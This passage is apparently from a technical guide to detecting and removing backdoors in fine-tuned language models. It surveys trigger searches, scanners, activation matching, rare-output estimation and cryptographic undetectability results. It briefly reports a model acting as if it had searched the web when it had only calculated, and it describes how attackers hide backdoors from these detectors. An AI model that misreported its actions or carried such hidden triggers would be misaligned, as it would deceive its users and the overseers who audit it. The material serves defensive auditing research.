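A backdoor can survive the removal of low-variance changes if it uses high-variance directions, as with the neuron that fires only when three ordinary features occur together. Removing low-variance changes leaves the change in the matrix leading into that neuron, and in the down-projection it only restores the base model's weights for the neuron. If those base weights already produce a harmful effect when the neuron fires, the backdoor still works. Pruning the neuron would remove the backdoor, along with anything else the neuron does.

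Triggers such as a famous person's name raise the same problem because they appear in ordinary text. By analogy with fine-pruning, clean fine-tuning after the cut is a sensible second step for these triggers. It can update the weights that common inputs use, but it may weaken such a backdoor without removing it, as the speech and traffic-sign results show.

### Checks after removal

A cleaned model needs tests of what it has lost as well as of what remains:

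1. Recompute the band table from the saved weights. The low bands should be empty apart from rounding error.
2. Compare the cleaned and fine-tuned models' predictions on ordinary text that played no part in estimating Σ. Run the whole model, not single layers.
3. Test the rare abilities the developer intended, such as specialised vocabulary, less common languages and corrected facts.
4. Measure refusals of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, and refusals of harmless ones. Compare both with the base model as well as the fine-tuned one, because the cut can return the model to the base model's behaviour.
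5. Try every candidate trigger from the weight readings on both the fine-tuned and the cleaned model. A candidate that worked before the cut and fails afterwards is good evidence of a removed backdoor.
6. Rank a large and varied body of text by ‖R x‖, the size of the output change that the cut deletes, and read the passages at the top. They may reveal an honest skill that the auditor should restore, or even the trigger.
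7. Train a backdoor into a clean fine-tune made with the suspect's recipe, apply the same cut with the same threshold, and measure how often the attack still works. Repeat this with several kinds of trigger, including common words, and apply the cut to clean fine-tunes too, to see how much harmless behaviour it normally costs.

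## Choosing between typical and worst-case inputs

Most checks on a fine-tuned or cleaned model run it on a set of inputs, and the choice of inputs determines what a pass means. Sampling ordinary prompts measures how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, while searching for the worst prompt tests what someone could make it do on purpose. An auditor who fears a backdoor mainly needs the search, but a search that finds nothing supports a much weaker conclusion than a clean sample does.

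### The case for typical inputs

Auditors can sample ordinary prompts from a known source, so they can calculate error bars for the results. If n independent prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is about three in a million for a million prompts. Hand-picked hard prompts don't allow this calculation, because nobody knows how often users send anything like them.

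An evaluator can also check a forecast based on ordinary prompts against the model's behaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. They cut off conversations with an older model at a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They then used an automated grader to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and later in the new model's real conversations.

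When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. So difficult prompts can be a poor guide to whether a new model will cause more harm in ordinary use.

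For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst error was in forecasting how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers can fix, and much less to the choice of conversations.

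Another advantage of realistic prompts is that they don't look like tests. This matters because a backdoor triggered by a sign of real use would stay off in an obvious test. When asked to tell tests from real conversations, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labeled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

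An outside auditor has no private logs but can use public conversations instead. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

Every model, with or without a backdoor, also fails worst-case testing if the standard is that no prompt may cause harm. In Mou and colleagues' experiment, a few jailbreaks still worked even after the refusal training that ruined the model's general knowledge.

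### The case for worst-case inputs

Like the Markov bound, a failure rate offers no protection against an attacker who sends the trigger in every prompt.

Rare accidents also matter when a model has many users. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). Yet in a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, such a failure would occur about ten times daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calls rare unsafe behaviour inevitable at that scale, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) warns that severe behaviours concentrate where evaluation is weakest.

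Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky prompts more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, which would help with rare accidents. But this requires guessing which prompts are risky, and nobody would have reason to suspect an invented phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

Every model fails on some inputs, so the auditor should compare the suspect with its base. A jailbreak that works equally well on both isn't evidence about the fine-tune. The auditor should run the same search, with the same effort, on the base model and a few clean fine-tunes, and look for failures that only the suspect has. A planted trigger should also work on many unrelated prompts, whereas many ordinary failures depend on the exact request. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) draws a related distinction between natural weaknesses, which anyone can potentially exploit, and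 the backdoors it constructs, which only someone with the secret key can use. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

The worst case could be taken over any of these sets:

- every vector up to a certain length
- every vector that some text produces at the layer in question
- every text that might reach the model

To cover all vectors of bounded length, the auditor can use the bound for normalised inputs, √d times the spectral norm of ΔW. This bound is easy to compute but far too strict, because it covers vectors that no text produces. With inputs of length 64, a threshold of 6 on the output change would reject the harmless change A as well as B.

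Restricting the set to vectors that real text can produce would remove this problem. The auditor can do this exactly in one place, the query, key and value matrices of the first attention layer in Llama-style models. These matrices multiply a normalised token vector that doesn't yet depend on the surrounding text, so the set contains one vector per token in the vocabulary, or 49,152 for SmolLM2-360M. Computing ‖ΔW x‖ for all of them takes seconds and gives the true worst case for those matrices.

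After that layer, each vector depends on all the text before it, and there are far too many possible texts to check them all. Khilar's scan scores every token after a few neutral openings, which covers only a sample of them. Another approach is to fit a probability distribution to recorded activations and treat anything reasonably likely under it as possible. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, fitted such distributions to small language models. The error with Gaussian distributions was typically about five times as large as with distributions that allow more extreme values. Even with the better choice, they traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit at the extremes. This matters to an auditor because a trigger may well produce an extreme activation.

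An exact answer for one layer still wouldn't settle whether the model is safe, because later layers may ignore the change or amplify it.

Ideally, an auditor would find out whether any text that might reach the model causes harmful behaviour. For a model that browses the web or reads files, this includes web pages, documents and the output of other programs, because an attacker can put a trigger in any of them. There are too many possible texts to test them all. SmolLM2's tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens, and its vocabulary allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. Trying each one once, at a million prompts per second, would take about 185,000 years. Auditors therefore have to search selectively, which can prove that a backdoor exists but can't rule one out.

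### Searching with few clues

Searches that start with little information have done badly. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to recover planted triggers, methods that adjust a prompt step by step to produce the bad output reached a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia models. According to Khilar, the organisers considered this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

The trading firm Jane Street set a harder puzzle by planting backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants received all the weights and could query the models for answers and activations. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an entrant's account, describes an automated assistant that sent the models a wide variety of prompts. It lists this among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

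An auditor who knows what a backdoor does can still fail to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the backdoor's behaviour and that the trigger has a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than being an arbitrary string. They looked for changes to the model's activations that produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes with a sparse autoencoder. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

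### Microsoft's scanner

A more successful approach looks for triggers in text the model has memorised. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, starts from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. Given only the markers that normally open a conversation, such a model may write out parts of those examples, including the trigger. The paper's scanner collects this text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how the model reacts to them.

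Microsoft describes two signs that a prompt contains a backdoor trigger. The model tends to attend to the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable if the backdoor always produces the same reply.

Backdoors also often respond to damaged or partial copies of their triggers, which makes the search far easier. In some of the models, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor. If any one token of a four-token trigger works, the auditor has 49,152 tokens to try instead of 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences.

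The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms, according to Khilar's summary of the paper. It needs no base model and no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The tests covered models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including some fine-tuned with adapters.

The scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed reply. It found a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which can take many forms, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, according to the same paper, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. An attacker who edits the weights directly uses no poisoned examples, so the model can't leak any.

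### Looking for the neighbourhood of a trigger

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use the limits of ordinary data to help the auditor. They train a clean public model, ideally the suspect model's base, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the largest remaining differences.

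The three-direction example shows why this could work. Suppose the suspect contains both A and B. When trained on ordinary inputs, the clean model quickly learns to copy A but almost none of B, for the same reason that clean fine-tuning barely removes B. The remaining difference between the models is therefore almost entirely B. An input with a component of 0.03 along u₃, a hundredth of the trigger's, produces a difference of 0.06. That difference is far too small to switch on the behaviour, but it stands out because it is 30 times B's usual effect.

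One of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoors makes the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They compared 518 groups of ten prompts. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without any obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above the benign average, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. Neither kind of prompt contains the trigger. Prompts that did contain it scored 204.

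A score of 6.1 is strong evidence that something is unusual, but a score of 2.7 is not, because one or two of the 518 groups would reach it by chance if benign scores were Gaussian. The near-trigger signal also varied between backdoors. For two of the other backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues trained, separate sets of near-misses scored below 1 on average, although the triggers themselves scored 10.4 and 7.7.

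The test somewhat favoured the method because the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, although a language model wrote most of the prompts without being told about any backdoor. The researchers argue that any large collection of prompts would include such topics, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a narrow trigger. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related topics, and they don't expect the method to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts.

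Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the clean model. At the strongest setting, the "harry potter" group fell from first place to 86th, but the trigger worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that hiding the signal weakens the backdoor. An attacker might still accept a milder setting that put the group in 31st place and left the trigger working 48% of the time. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss it, and the attacker could resend the trigger if it failed. However, that version also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which could expose it in other tests.

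### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Some methods estimate how often a model produces a certain output without waiting for it to appear. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) formally defines the problem as finding the probability that a model ranks a target token first, given a distribution of prompts. The probabilities of interest range from around one in 100,000 to one in a billion, which is too small to estimate by ordinary sampling.

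Parulekar and Liu break the rare event into a series of more common ones. They draw many activations from the fitted distribution, keep those closest to producing the target token, and generate new activations near those. They repeat this with a stricter requirement each time until the activations produce the token. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept, so eight rounds that each keep a tenth give 10⁻⁸.

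They tested the new method on models with one, two and four layers, for which earlier researchers had measured the true probabilities by running more than four billion prompts. Methods that search over text often found no prompt that produced the target, so they estimated its probability as zero. That is the most dangerous error for an auditor, because the model appears to pass perfectly. An older method that works on activations avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high. The new method was less biased, although its errors varied more from token to token.

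The 2024 paper ranked the text searches above the activation methods. Parulekar and Liu point out that its scoring first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which also corrected estimates of zero. An auditor can't make this adjustment because they don't know the true probabilities.

Newer work studies larger models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* makes ten open-weight and two frontier models consume excessive computing resources and estimates how likely this is under a reference distribution of prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead fixes one prompt and estimates how often a sampled answer is harmful. The second approach could help an auditor who has found a suspicious phrase that triggers harmful answers only occasionally.

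All of these methods require the auditor to specify which output or behaviour to look for, but a backdoor's behaviour may be unknown. Methods that average over prompts also have the same limit as any failure rate, so they are better suited to rare accidents than to deliberate attacks.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that some planted backdoors are undetectable, starting with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. One construction in that paper hides a check for a digital signature in the model. The model misbehaves only when the input carries a valid signature, which requires a secret key to produce, so an auditor who can only run the model has no practical chance of finding a trigger. Other constructions in the paper hide the backdoor even from someone who reads the weights, but they apply to simple networks with random weights.

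In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to ordinary trained image classifiers. They add a hidden pattern to some of the weights and cover it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from the original with only noise added is as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. On one standard image dataset, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

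This proof compares the backdoored model with the base model plus noise, and an auditor who has the base model can see that someone added noise. Rounding also adds noise, but the number format limits its size. The auditor may be unable to prove that the extra noise hides a backdoor, but the proof doesn't rule out rejecting a model whose developer can't explain the noise. The noise also acts on every input direction, so it would raise the data-weighted norm.

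*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a narrower class of networks. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody can reliably tell the backdoored model from an honestly generated one by reading its weights. The result requires the first layer to be a random matrix that the attacker generates and training never changes. The backdoor is a secret vector that the attacker can add to any input while hardly changing the output. This is nearly the opposite of change B, in which an unusual input causes a large change in the output. The backdoor would also be in the base model, because the first layer's ΔW is zero.

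*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a construction for language models that builds cryptographic circuits directly into a transformer's weights. Another approach covers language models in theory by scrambling a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals only what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this approach far from practical and note that even the honest models would have to contain scrambled programs.

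In all of these constructions, the attacker builds the weights or controls the randomness used to make them. Khilar argues that this is why reading weights can still work on fine-tunes, where the backdoor usually has to be learned from examples.

### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

When the trigger is a single phrase, finding it nearly solves the problem. In six of Khilar's models, deleting the recovered token from prompts cut attack success from 100% to 5% on average. But a trigger can also be a rule, such as a writing style, which an attacker can satisfy in endless ways. The defender then needs to recover the rule itself, and Kaneko asks whether an attacker could plant one that can't be recovered.

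Kaneko proves that this can't happen if the rule enters the training only through the labels on poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker trains a model on 10,000 examples, labelled according to whether they contain the trigger, and the model then recognises new triggers with few errors. The training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with 10,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and expect an equally accurate model. It follows that if no efficient procedure can learn the rule from examples, the attacker can't train it into a model this way.

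The experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and prompts made of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, the backdoor fires if the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the hard version, it multiplies each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, adds the results, and fires if the remainder after dividing by 1,024 is at least 512. The table gives the range across the four models with 10,000 trigger examples, where 0.5 is chance.

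| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on training examples | Attacker's accuracy on new examples | Defender's accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.90–0.94 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.82–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of the training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone didn't stop the attacker from recovering the backdoor.

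The proof shows that a defender faces no obstacle beyond getting labelled examples, but getting them is most of the problem for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't provide these examples, and that recovering a rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

One experiment tested a way to close this gap. The backdoor fired only if a prompt contained all of several strings, and an existing search tool proposed likely triggers. The defender labeled each prompt by running the backdoored model on it. This worked as well as perfect labels for one or two strings and needed more examples for three to eight. At ten strings, most runs failed. However, the search tool was given the target reply, which an auditor usually wouldn't know.

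The proof also assumes that the rule reaches the model only through the labels. A developer who hands over a fine-tuned model may have edited the weights by hand or added a term to the training objective that depends on the trigger. The auditor can't rule this out by inspecting the model file. Repeating the fine-tuning on the developer's data would help, provided the auditor also chooses the random seed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the randomness even when the rest of the training is honest. The retrained model would still learn any backdoor in the data, but the auditor could then search the data for it.

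### What each test supports

No single test covers every text that might reach the model, so the auditor should state each result with the inputs and attacker it assumes.

| Test | What a pass allows the auditor to say | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Low data-weighted norm | On text like the sample, this weight change rarely has a large effect on the layer's output | How large the effect is on a rare input, and what earlier layers contribute |
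| Band shares that match clean fine-tunes | The change is spread over input directions much as in harmless fine-tunes with the same recipe | Backdoors in common directions, and adapters that spread a trigger's direction too thinly to notice |
| Small spectral norm, multiplied by √d | No prompt can make this change move the layer's output beyond the limit | The combined effect of all layers; many harmless fine-tunes also fail this test |
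| Every token scored at the first attention layer | No token makes these matrices' outputs change by more than the measured maximum | All later matrices, and phrases that matter only as a whole |
| No failures on n sampled prompts | The failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, for this source of prompts | Triggers that the source lacks, and failures that the grader misses |
| Low estimated probability of a rare output | The specified output is rare for the specified prompts, if the method's assumptions hold | Other outputs, and prompts that an attacker chooses |
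| Nothing suspicious in the weight readings | No trigger or behaviour stands out against clean fine-tunes | Small backdoors in large fine-tunes, and attackers who trained against the reading |
| No unusual groups after activation matching | None of the tested topics produces activations that ordinary prompts fail to explain | Arbitrary strings, and topics that nobody tested |
| Nothing found by Microsoft's scanner | The text that the model leaked contains no string that acts like a trigger | Triggers that the model didn't memorise, and backdoors with varied replies |
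| Prompt search on the suspect and its base | This search, with this much effort, found no failure that fine-tuning added | Triggers that the search missed, and backdoors already in the base |
| Trial backdoors disabled by the variance cut | The cut works on backdoors like the ones in the trial | Backdoors that use other directions or other kinds of trigger |
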